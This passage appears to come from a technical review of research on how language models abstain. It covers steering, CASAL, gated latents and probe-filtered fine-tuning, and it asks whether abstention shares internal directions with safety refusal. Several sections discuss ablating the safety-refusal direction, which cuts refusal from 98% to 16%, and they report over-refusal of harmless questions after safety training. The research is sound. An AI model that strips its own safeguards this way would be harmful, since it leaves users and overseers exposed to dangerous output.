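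Newer evidence also links reasoning to a lower threshold for answering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains a model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. Before this training, the model gave wrong answers at high "RE" (apparently reasoning effort) to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low RE. After the training, the figure was 12%. Judging whether the extra effort was worthwhile before the training would also require the share of these questions that the model answered correctly at high RE.

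Abstention rates also depend heavily on the model and the form of the question. In the four-phase study, models abstained on 27% to 82% of the same questions, not counting Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers excluded because it abstained on only 4%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an abstention rate of 34.5% on true-or-false questions but at most 7.4% on four-option questions under the same manipulation. When the "Unknown" option was removed and the models had to answer true-or-false questions they had abstained on, they were right 52.5% to 83.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the upper end of that range, the models had abstained on many questions they could answer correctly.

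## What happens when abstention is strengthened

Adding an abstention direction should replace some hallucinations with "I don't know", but it should also make a model decline some questions it could have answered. At the strongest setting in the passage experiments by Lavi and colleagues, the models almost never hallucinated because they abstained on nearly every question, answerable or not.

### Uniform and gated steering

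Uniform steering adds the same vector for every question. Suppose a model computes an abstention score for each question and abstains when the score is above 1.5. The scores have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The model then abstains on 7 of 100 answerable questions and 50 of 100 unanswerable ones. If steering adds 0.75 to every score, these counts rise to 23 and 77. That prevents 27 hallucinations but also makes the model abstain on 16 more questions it knows the answers to. As with the lowered bar in the earlier signal example, the AUROC doesn't change.

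Gated steering multiplies the vector by a number g(x) between 0 and 1 that depends on the question:

x' = x + g(x) m r

Ideally, g(x) is near 1 when the model should abstain and near 0 when it should answer. But if the gate simply rises with the model's own abstention score, it raises higher scores more and leaves the questions in the same order, so some uniform shift would produce exactly the same abstentions. To improve on a uniform shift, the gate must use information that the model's decision does not already reflect.

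Suppose a probe flags 80% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, whatever their abstention scores, and steering makes the model abstain on every flagged question. The model then also abstains on 40 of the 50 unanswerable questions it used to answer, and on about 5 of the 93 answerable ones:

| | Abstentions on 100 answerable questions | Abstentions on 100 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
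| No steering | 7 | 50 |
| Uniform steering | 23 | 77 |
| Gated steering | 12 | 90 |

Xiros and colleagues saw a benefit of this kind when they steered only at tokens where a probe indicated an unsolvable problem.

### Training a layer to do the steering

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, train part of one layer to reproduce the effect of steering, so that no intervention is needed while the model is running. They first sort questions by having the model answer each one ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They leave out the rest.

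Next, they take the activation a(x) at the last token of each question, at one chosen layer, and compute the difference v between the mean for unknown questions and the mean for known ones. Each question then gets a target activation:

t(x) = a(x) + αv if the question is unknown

t(x) = a(x) − αv if the question is known

Here α sets how far apart the targets move the two groups. If the groups' means are a distance D apart, the targets' means are (1 + 2α)D apart, which is three times as far when α = 1. The researchers choose the layer by steering at each candidate and picking the one that best reduces hallucination on unknown questions while preserving accuracy on known ones.

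Finally, they train a submodule of that layer's feed-forward network to minimise the average squared distance between the layer's output and the targets. This is the only training objective, and it uses no example replies. The trained weights then replace the original ones.

The trained layer has no labels to go by, so it has to work out from a question's activations which way to push. Suppose those activations leave a probability p that the question is unknown. If both groups count equally, as they do in the training, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two targets, weighted by their probabilities:

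a + pαv − (1 − p)αv = a + (2p − 1)αv

The push is fully towards abstaining when p = 1, zero when p = 0.5, and fully towards answering when p = 0. An ideally trained layer would therefore act as a gate that can also steer the model towards answering, though a small submodule can only approximate this.

### What CASAL gains and costs

Yang and colleagues compare CASAL with three kinds of fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. All three used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. For TriviaQA, they trained on questions based on Wikipedia and tested on questions based on other web pages. For PopQA, they trained and tested on different groups of questions.

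| Test | Method | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA | Supervised | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| TriviaQA | DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| TriviaQA | GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| TriviaQA | CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |
| PopQA | None | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
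| PopQA | Supervised | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| PopQA | DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| PopQA | GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| PopQA | CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

The researchers report that CASAL reduced hallucination by about 30–40%, apparently in percentage points. In these tests, the reduction was 18 points on TriviaQA and 51 on PopQA. Fine-tuning prevented nearly as many hallucinations. CASAL caused less over-abstention than fine-tuning on TriviaQA, but on PopQA its results are hard to distinguish from those of supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

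CASAL loses more correct answers to known questions than the over-abstention rate suggests. In every row, the last two columns add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the known questions that the model answered. If so, on 100 known and 100 unknown TriviaQA questions, CASAL would prevent about 13 wrong answers and lose about 9 correct ones. On PopQA it would prevent about 45 and lose about 6. These totals account for roughly 5 new wrong answers to known questions in each test. The TriviaQA result is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least two thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. The figures also leave out borderline questions, where the trained layer should be most likely to push the model the wrong way.

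CASAL's efficiency is easier to establish. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. It also needed less than a thirtieth of LoRA's computation per token, because it trains one layer in isolation and computes the error at a single token, while the other methods have to run the whole network and score every token of the reply. Training with CASAL barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science.

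The evidence on unseen domains is less reliable. Training with CASAL on TriviaQA reportedly lowered hallucination on EntityQA, Ferrando and colleagues' set of questions about players, films, cities and songs, from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the starting figures for hallucination and accuracy are identical to those for TriviaQA, and another table gives the unaltered model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.6%, not 95.8%. The comparison between methods does not depend on the starting figures. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated on 23.1% of unknown questions and declined 29.8% of known ones, compared with 11.7% and 13.8% for the model trained with CASAL.

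The method also reduced hallucination in other kinds of model. In the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B, hallucination on questions about dishes from around the world fell from 72.4% to 33.3%, though over-abstention rose from 13.9% to 25.4%. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token, hallucination fell by 42.9%.

In an appendix to the September 2025 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues compare CASAL with adding the steering vector while the model runs. Both methods reduced hallucination, but steering at layer 30 cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10%. They contrast this with CASAL's accuracy of at least 70%, though that figure is for layers 10 to 20. The appendix is inconsistent about whether steering made the model refuse more known questions. If it didn't, accuracy fell because steering made the answers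 worse, not because the model abstained too often.

Another problem is that some of the printed replies from Llama 3.1 8B abstain and then make an error. Scoring these replies as abstentions misses the errors. Asked about the religion of Father Jean Bernard, the trained model usually said it could not verify who he was, but some replies went on to name other priests, such as "Jean-Bernard Vonnard". Asked for the genre of "I Wanna Be A Hippy", which is by Technohead, it sometimes said it could not find the song and then credited a similar one to Technotronic.

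### A gate made of latents

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steer with sparse autoencoder latents and an explicit gate. Their main model is LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images. To find the latents, they built 25,000 multiple-choice questions, each with an "Unanswerable" option. That option is correct for 20,000 of them, which fall equally into four types:

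- The question comes with the wrong image.
- The question asks about an object that is not in the image.
- The question makes a false assumption about the image.
- The correct answer is missing from the options.

They kept only the questions that the model had handled correctly, so the latents would reflect both the labels and the model's behavior. Abstention latents were more active when the model chose "Unanswerable", and commitment latents were more active when it chose the right answer. The main experiments used the top three latents of each type.

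Let v₍A₎ be the sum of the abstention latents' directions, each scaled to length one, and v₍C₎ the same sum for the commitment latents. The method has three modes. "Abstention-up" adds v₍A₎, "commitment-down" subtracts v₍C₎, and "bidirectional" does both. The vector goes in at every token of the prompt, including those for the image, but not during the reply. Its strength depends on the gate:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

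Here u is the average activation of the abstention latents at the last token of the prompt. The threshold τ is halfway between the average u on questions the model should abstain from and the average on answerable ones, and T is a quarter of the gap between those averages. An average question the model should abstain from is therefore 2T above the threshold and gets 88% of the full push, while an average answerable question gets 12%.

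On separate validation questions, the researchers tried every mode with and without the gate. They chose bidirectional, gated steering for all the tests below, which is some evidence that the gate helps. The mathematics and MuSiQue tests used Qwen3.5 2B, with latents from mathematics problems. The table compares steering with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and with the best of six methods that reject low-confidence answers after the model has produced them:

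| Test | Unaltered | Instruction | Best rejection method | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA, altered questions about images | 35.2 | 11.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| MM-UPD, correct answer missing from the options | 24.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
| MM-UPD, options that do not fit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.5 |
| MM-UPD, question that does not fit the image | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Mathematics | 71.1 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
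| MuSiQue | 61.1 | 51.6 | 61.1 | 59.9 |

The MM-UPD score is the percentage of question pairs on which the model both answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. Each of the other scores is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and the abstention rate on unanswerable ones, so it is low if either is low.

On UNK-VQA, the instruction raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8% but cut accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%. Steering with Dr. No raised abstention to 50.3% and lowered accuracy to 31.5%. On 100 questions of each kind, steering would therefore prevent 17 unsupported answers and lose 6 correct ones. Hasanov and colleagues write that steering beats the instruction on all three MM-UPD tests, but in their figures the instruction does better on two. Combining the two methods gave the best result when the options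 did not fit the question (55.5) and the worst on UNK-VQA (7.6).

The researchers also applied the same steering formula directly to the residual stream, without latents. This method scored 38.2 on UNK-VQA, so the latents added almost nothing there, but they added 3 to 6 points on the MM-UPD tests.

The gate can strengthen abstention only when the latents detect a problem. They did this best when the question did not fit the image or the options, and worst when the correct answer was missing from the options. In that case the image and question make sense together, so the model has to compare its own answer with the options to find that none matches. For MuSiQue, Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the problem appears only after the model has combined several passages, which may be too late for latents read at the end of the prompt. Even where steering works, it improves only slightly on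 rejecting low-confidence answers, as expected if the model's decision already reflects much of what the latents detect.

In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) take a related approach to correcting errors. Their method calibrates when and how strongly to steer, and abstains if no confident correction is possible. They report that it outperforms existing methods without making the model worse.

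### Using an internal signal to choose training examples

Abstention fine-tuning trains a model to answer questions it knows and to reply "I don't know" to the rest. The labels usually depend on whether the model's earlier reply was right, so a lucky guess can mislabel an unknown question as known. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's activations to filter out unreliable examples.

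They first trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The points at which the probe is undecided form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a dividing line in a space with many dimensions. The signed distance of an activation x from it is

d = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖

where w and b are the probe's weights and constant. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the activation (3, 1) is at a distance of 1.6, so the probe confidently predicts a right answer. The activation (1, 0.6) is at 0.08, so the prediction is close to a guess. The researchers applied the probe to the remaining TriviaQA questions and kept the quarter farthest from the hyperplane. They paired questions on the positive side with the correct answer and those on the negative side with "I don't know", then fine-tuned the model on these examples.

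Their main score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 48.8 | 58.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuning, labels from replies | 74.4 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning, labels from the probe | 75.7 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
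| Fine-tuning, farthest quarter only | 77.1 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 61.6 |

Fine-tuning was far better than the instruction on TriviaQA, its training dataset, but on Natural Questions, fine-tuning with labels from replies had no advantage. Distance from the hyperplane matters. When An and colleagues trained Qwen on the nearest quarter of questions instead, its TriviaQA score was 73.2. But a filter that needs no access to the activations did nearly as well as their method. Keeping only questions for which ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong gave a score of 76.2, slightly better than the 75.6 from a version of their method that reads the activation after the model has answered.

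The combined score can also hide a poor trade-off. In another test, every question came with a passage that contained the answer:

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% | |
| Instruction to abstain | 58.1% | 17.9% | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning, labels from replies | 61.0% | 11.8% | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning, labels from the probe | 67.3% | 13.0% | 61.0 |
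| Fine-tuning, farthest quarter only | 51.5% | 9.2% | 61.8 |

Fine-tuning with labels from replies gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the instruction did. Keeping only the farthest quarter of the probe's labels gave about 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than using all of them, but also about 16 fewer correct ones. It is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good, even though its combined score is slightly higher.

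An and colleagues also varied the proportion of real answers in a training set of 20,000 examples. A larger proportion increased both correct answers and hallucinations. They conclude that abstention fine-tuning cannot eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time.

### Why amplification had such different effects

Amplifying one unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B abstain on nearly every question about unknown names. But the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied still gave many false answers, even under extreme amplification of the components that promote abstention. Different methods could explain much of this gap.

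Steering along the latent's direction adds the same very large vector whether or not the model represents the name as unfamiliar. Multiplication only scales what a component already writes, so tripling the output of a component that writes almost nothing on a question has little effect. Multiplication can also make the model abstain less, because some components labelled "abstention-promoting" push it towards answering.

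The interventions also acted at different places. Ferrando and colleagues added the latent's direction in a middle layer, both at the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, so it could affect many later computations. When Che and Li set the latent to an equally extreme value at the name alone, the effect was much smaller. The components that promote abstention tend to be in later layers, so changing them can affect less of the network.

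The questions and scoring probably widened the gap. The latent tracks unfamiliar names, and every question in the Gemma test was about an unfamiliar name. Nguyen and colleagues used passages that lacked the answer and questions with no definitive answer, where the names may be familiar. Phrase matching may have overstated abstention in the Gemma study, and the short list of abstaining tokens may have understated it in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

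Model size may matter too, because steering with the latent had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. An experimenter could separate these explanations by applying both interventions to the same model and questions, matching the size of their changes to the residual stream, and having the same judge score the full replies.

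## How abstention differs inside the model from safety refusal

A model may decline to give someone's birthday because it does not know it, or decline to give instructions because they are dangerous. Both replies often open with the same apology. If abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism, weakening abstention to get more answers may also weaken safety refusal, and removing safety refusal might lead the model to make more things up.

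Researchers have taken three positions on this. The mechanisms could be separate and only the apologies alike. There could be one mechanism for declining, with the reason added afterwards. Or the two could share a core and each have parts of its own. Ablation should distinguish the three:

| Position | Ablating the safety-refusal direction | Ablating the abstention direction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Only safety refusal falls | Only abstention falls |
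| One mechanism | Both fall equally | Both fall equally |
| Shared core | Both fall, safety refusal more | Both fall, abstention more |

### Nearly perpendicular directions in Llama

The main evidence that abstention and safety refusal are separate inside the model comes from *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026), which computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Across the layers, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. At the strongest setting, ablating the safety-refusal direction cut safety refusal from 98% to 16%, while abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error.

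This matches only half of the first row of the table. Ablating the abstention direction had little effect even on abstention, so the experiment cannot show whether safety refusal would remain if abstention were removed. A probe separated the two classes of abstention prompts with 100% accuracy on held-out examples, so the activations contained the distinction. The effect could be weak because the signals are redundant or because the model does not use this direction.

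The cosines were also low in Qwen3 8B (−0.039) and Gemma 2 9B (0.123), at the layer where the safety-refusal direction was strongest. Other studies found similar values, including 0.087 between Du and Hu's direction for impossible problems and safety refusal, and 0.19 between Itai and colleagues' missing-knowledge and safety directions.

These cosines indicate overlap only if they are larger than those between unrelated directions. Random directions in n dimensions have cosines of about ±1/√n, so 0.19 is small but above chance, and even 0.049 is about three times the typical value for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, so two unrelated differences between prompts' activations can have a larger cosine than two random vectors. A fairer comparison would be with a direction for an irrelevant distinction, such as that between French and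 English prompts.

### Matched requests and a much larger overlap

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, argue for a shared core. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in nearly the same words. One set asks how to find these phone numbers:

| | Model should decline | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
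| Safety | A named neighbour in the user's building | The building's management office |

The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a copy of each that they trained first to abstain and then to refuse harmful requests. The copies make it less likely that a difference between the two behaviours only reflects how the developers taught them. Of the 269 sets that passed earlier checks, the researchers kept the 213 on which all six models declined and answered as intended.

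For each behaviour, they subtracted the mean activation on the answerable prompts from the mean on their counterparts. The cosine between the two directions was highest a quarter to half of the way through the network, where it ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. The newer Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B gave 0.78 and 0.72. On a second set of 125 matched examples, Qwen3.5 9B gave 0.76.

A probe trained to separate prompts the models should decline from those they should answer had an AUROC about 0.45 higher than the same probe with shuffled labels. For a probe trained to separate missing-knowledge prompts from unsafe ones, the difference was only about 0.11. So at the end of the prompt, the activations distinguish declining from answering much more clearly than they distinguish the reasons for declining.

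### Why a projection of 0.95 adds nothing

Son and colleagues also define a common direction, the bisector of the other two, and report that each has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto it. They take this to mean that most of each direction is shared. But the projection follows from the cosine alone. Let a and b be the two directions, each of length one, with cosine c. Then ‖a + b‖² = 2 + 2c, and the projection of a onto the bisector is

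a·(a + b) / ‖a + b‖ = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2)

The projection is 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. Aaliyan's c = 0.049 still gives 0.72. Perpendicular directions, which have nothing in common, give 0.71, so the baseline for the projection is 0.71 rather than zero.

The remainder of a is (a − b)/2 and the remainder of b is (b − a)/2. The "knowledge-specific" and "safety-specific" components are therefore equal and opposite vectors, and their length, √((1 − c)/2), gives the same information as the cosine c.

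### Transfer from safety to knowledge, and back

A probe trained on the safety prompts classified 80% to 86% of the missing-knowledge prompts and their controls correctly, about the same accuracy as on the safety prompts. A probe trained on the missing-knowledge prompts was 95% to 96% accurate on that kind of prompt but only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while abstention depends more on a later stage that assesses whether the model can answer.

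The cosine cannot explain the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. Thresholds could explain part of it. Suppose both behaviours use one identical direction, along which answerable prompts have components around 0, unsafe ones around 2 and missing-knowledge ones around 3.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each probe puts its threshold halfway between its own two groups, at 1 for safety and 1.75 for missing knowledge:

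| Probe trained on | Accuracy on safety prompts | Accuracy on missing-knowledge prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 84% | 92% |
| Missing knowledge | 78% | 96% |

Each probe's accuracy on the kind of refusal it was trained on is close to the measured value, and transfer from safety to knowledge is 14 points better than the reverse. The measured gap is 22 to 27 points, so this effect could explain much of it but probably not all. Son and colleagues report accuracy at the original threshold. The AUROC for transfer doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would show how much asymmetry remains.

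### Late layers and the stated reason

Son and colleagues interpreted the directions by examining which words each one promotes in the model's output. In the last layer of their retrained Llama, the common direction promotes "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". Along the difference between the two directions, the missing-knowledge end promotes words such as "presently", and the safety end promotes words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They describe a process in which the model first commits to declining and later specifies why.

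The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about timing. The researchers projected both directions at every layer onto the axis that separates them in the final layer. The two components stay near zero for most of the network and then move apart, one positive and one negative. But the definition of the axis guarantees opposite signs in the final layer. The researchers also didn't normalize the directions, and activations generally grow through the layers, which would make any separation look larger near the end. They did find the same late separation with axes taken from other layers.

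Adding either direction made the retrained models decline more of the prompts they should answer. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In one example from the paper, adding the knowledge-specific part made the model cite uncertainty, and adding the safety-specific part made it cite safety. Son and colleagues did not subtract or ablate the directions, so they show that adding either one can make a model decline, but not that the models need the shared part for both behaviours.

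*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), another study of Gemma 2 9B, also links late layers to wording. It separates a component for harmful content from one for questions about the model itself. Ablating the harmful-content component at layer 31 of 42 turned first-person refusals into third-person warnings that a request was dangerous. This ablation also affected refusals of questions about the model, but the two components were easier to separate at layer 20. Neither component concerns missing knowledge, so the study supports only the general idea that late layers shape how a model declines.

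### Different directions with similar effects

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of request that a model should decline or that it declines by mistake. Six concern safety or content policy, one consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and four concern other problems:

- Incomplete requests, which lack necessary details.
- Indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer.
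- Unsupported requests, which need an ability the model lacks.
- Humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person.

None is purely about missing knowledge, though the indeterminate requests come close to abstention as defined here.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions for these categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest. The typical values could arise without a shared signal for declining, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the mean of the same pool of harmless prompts. For example, suppose three groups of prompts have means equally far from the overall average, in perpendicular directions. Subtracting the third mean from each of the other two gives vectors with a cosine of 0.5, even though the groups have nothing in common.

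Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma at high strength made it decline at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control for how readily the model declines. But differences between the directions cannot show up at high strength, because the model declines nearly everything. At a lower strength, the four directions for incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests made Gemma decline 47% to 71% of harmless requests, while the other seven made it decline 96% to 100%. In the older Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at high strength.

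The directions differed more in the reasons models gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for unsupported requests said it was a text-based AI without a body. With the direction for incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand the question. Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal produced by the unsupported and humanizing directions. The link between direction and reason was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the humanizing direction most often led the model to give a safety reason.

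Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to a core of sparse autoencoder latents that all 11 categories share. For each category, they listed the 1,000 latents that best separated declined prompts from answered ones, and they report that 878 to 893 latents appear in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Those counts can't be right, because some pairs of lists have as few as 731 latents in common. The overlap is large either way, but few latents are active at any one token, so the lower parts of the lists may be filled with uninformative latents that happened to rank in the same order each time.

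Ablation gave a more mixed result. The researchers selected only requests that Gemma had declined, then ablated a safety-refusal direction. The model still declined 34% to 45% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests, compared with at most 15% in any safety category. More than half of the non-safety refusals therefore disappeared, which fits a shared core much better than separate mechanisms.

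### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain little of the disagreement, since all three studies include Gemma 2 9B:

| Study | Safety prompts | Other prompts | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Harmful requests | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.12 |
| Joad and colleagues | From the dataset WildGuardMix | Indeterminate requests from the dataset CoCoNot | 0.31 |
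| Son and colleagues | Requests such as a neighbour's phone number | Matched requests about invented things | 0.71 |
| Joad and colleagues | From CoCoNot | Indeterminate requests from CoCoNot | 0.72 |

The two results from Joad and colleagues use the same model, layer and indeterminate requests, so the choice of safety prompts alone raised the cosine between the two directions from 0.31 to 0.72. When the safety prompts and the indeterminate requests both come from CoCoNot and the harmless prompts come from WildGuardMix, the two directions also share whatever distinguishes the two datasets. The choice of layer matters less. Son and colleagues report the cosine at the layer where it is highest, but Aaliyan's highest value at any layer of Llama is only 0.183.

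Unmatched prompts can hide an overlap. Suppose each measured direction is the sum of a shared signal for declining, of length s, and a part of length t that reflects its own topic and wording. If the topic parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared signal, the cosine is

s² / (s² + t²)

which is 0.2 when t is twice s and 0.8 when t is half of s. The same shared core could therefore produce either a result like Itai and colleagues' or one like Son and colleagues'. Kazei found this kind of contamination in Qwen3-1.7B, where a difference in means between abstentions and wrong answers also picked up the topic of the questions and how recent their subjects were. Kazei did not test whether the abstention direction coincides with safety refusal.

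Matching can also create an overlap. In the phone number example, both prompts that the model should decline name an individual, and both that it should answer name an institution. A direction separating individuals from institutions would then be part of both differences, even if it had nothing to do with declining. Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of declined prompt were less similar to each other than the two kinds of answerable prompt. This rules out the shared sentence templates as the explanation for the similarity between prompts, but not a shared contrast like the one between individuals and institutions.

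The prompts' topics also make overlap between abstention and refusal more likely, because most of the 20 categories are about safety, such as forged documents, account theft and weapons. A model asked for a fictional person's phone number might decline because the person doesn't exist or because it doesn't give out private numbers, and the final filter checked only that it declined. If many of the supposed abstentions were partly safety refusals, the abstention and refusal directions would naturally be similar. The filter also removed every set on which even one model made something up, so the remaining prompts strongly elicit declining and underrepresent the questions that matter most for hallucination.

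Finally, addition and ablation differ in how sensitive they are to a small overlap. If two directions have cosine c, adding m units of one moves the activations by cm along the other. Ablating one removes only a share c² of a difference along the other:

| Cosine | Shift from adding 16 units | Share removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.19 | 3.0 | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 12.0 | 56% |

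If the safety-refusal and abstention directions have a cosine of 0.049, ablating the safety-refusal direction should leave abstention almost unchanged, as Aaliyan found. At a cosine of 0.19, ablation would still seem to have no effect, but strongly subtracting the direction might change some replies, as with Itai and colleagues' invented actress. Son and colleagues' cosines imply that ablating one direction would remove about half or more of the signal for the other. They could test this prediction on their own prompts.

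This arithmetic covers only effects within one layer. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervening on one direction can still affect another that is perpendicular to it. For example, a later layer might read the first direction and write along the second, so ablating the first would weaken the second. Low cosines alone therefore don't establish that the mechanisms are separate, and Aaliyan's ablation result is more persuasive than the angles.

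Joad and colleagues found that ablating any one of Gemma's directions for incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanizing requests removed fewer than 5% of the refusals of such requests, although adding the same directions caused declining almost everywhere. A null result from ablation therefore doesn't show that a direction has no effect on declining. The abstention direction may likewise be sufficient to cause declining but not necessary for it, which could explain Aaliyan's weak result.

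### Training one behaviour and changing the other

Son and colleagues' retrained models offer a different kind of evidence, which does not depend on choosing a direction. Before settling on their final copies, they trained versions on safety data alone and tested them on the trivia questions of TriviaQA:

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
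| Llama 3 8B | Safety only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety only | 39.5% | 20.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None added | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Safety only | 45.5% | 12.6% | 41.9% |

Training on safety data raised abstention on harmless trivia by 15 to 30 percentage points. In Llama, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so almost all the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. In Qwen, wrong answers fell by more than correct ones.

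A shared mechanism could explain this, but training changes much more than one mechanism. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by 5.5 points in Llama and 14.5 in Gemma, which suggests broader damage. In Qwen, where MMLU fell by only 1.5 points, the rise in abstention is better evidence of a connection.

The reverse effect is harder to assess. Training only for abstention raised refusal of harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset by 10 to 13 percentage points in all three models, but the starting rates are suspiciously low. The unaltered Llama reportedly refused only 21% of AdvBench requests, even though it refused every unsafe request in another test set, XSTest.

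### Do models without safety refusal hallucinate more?

The truthfulness test on which scores fell in Arditi and colleagues' experiments was TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. After they ablated safety refusal, scores on it dropped in all five of the models shown in their main comparison:

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 | −3.5 |
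| Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 |

On three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, the same models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points, in no consistent direction. The drops on TruthfulQA are not much larger, and for four of the five models the new score is within the 99% confidence interval of the original. But all five TruthfulQA scores fell, and Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away safety behaviour also lowered them.

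They attribute this to the test's categories, which include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies and so are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model without safety refusal might be more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory. It would then be less truthful, but no more likely to invent a birthday for a person it has no information about.

The test also provides little information about abstention. Arditi and colleagues followed the settings of the leaderboard version, which scores a model on the probabilities it gives to true and false answers supplied with each question, so the model never has to choose between "I don't know" and an answer of its own. A large rise in fabrication about unfamiliar names could therefore leave the score unchanged. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

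After safety ablation in Aaliyan's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B still abstained on 88% of the questions that called for abstention. It therefore answered at most 12% of them, compared with 18% before ablation, so fabrication on those questions cannot have increased overall. This is the best evidence that a model can lose most of its safety refusal without hallucinating more, but it comes from one model and one set of questions.

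The results from Joad and colleagues suggest the opposite for Gemma 2 9B. After the ablation, the model declined only 45% of the indeterminate requests it had declined before. Because such requests have no settled answer, at least some of the new replies were probably unsupported. But the judge recorded only whether the model declined, so a reply that discussed several possibilities and admitted that nobody knows would have counted the same as a confidently made-up answer.
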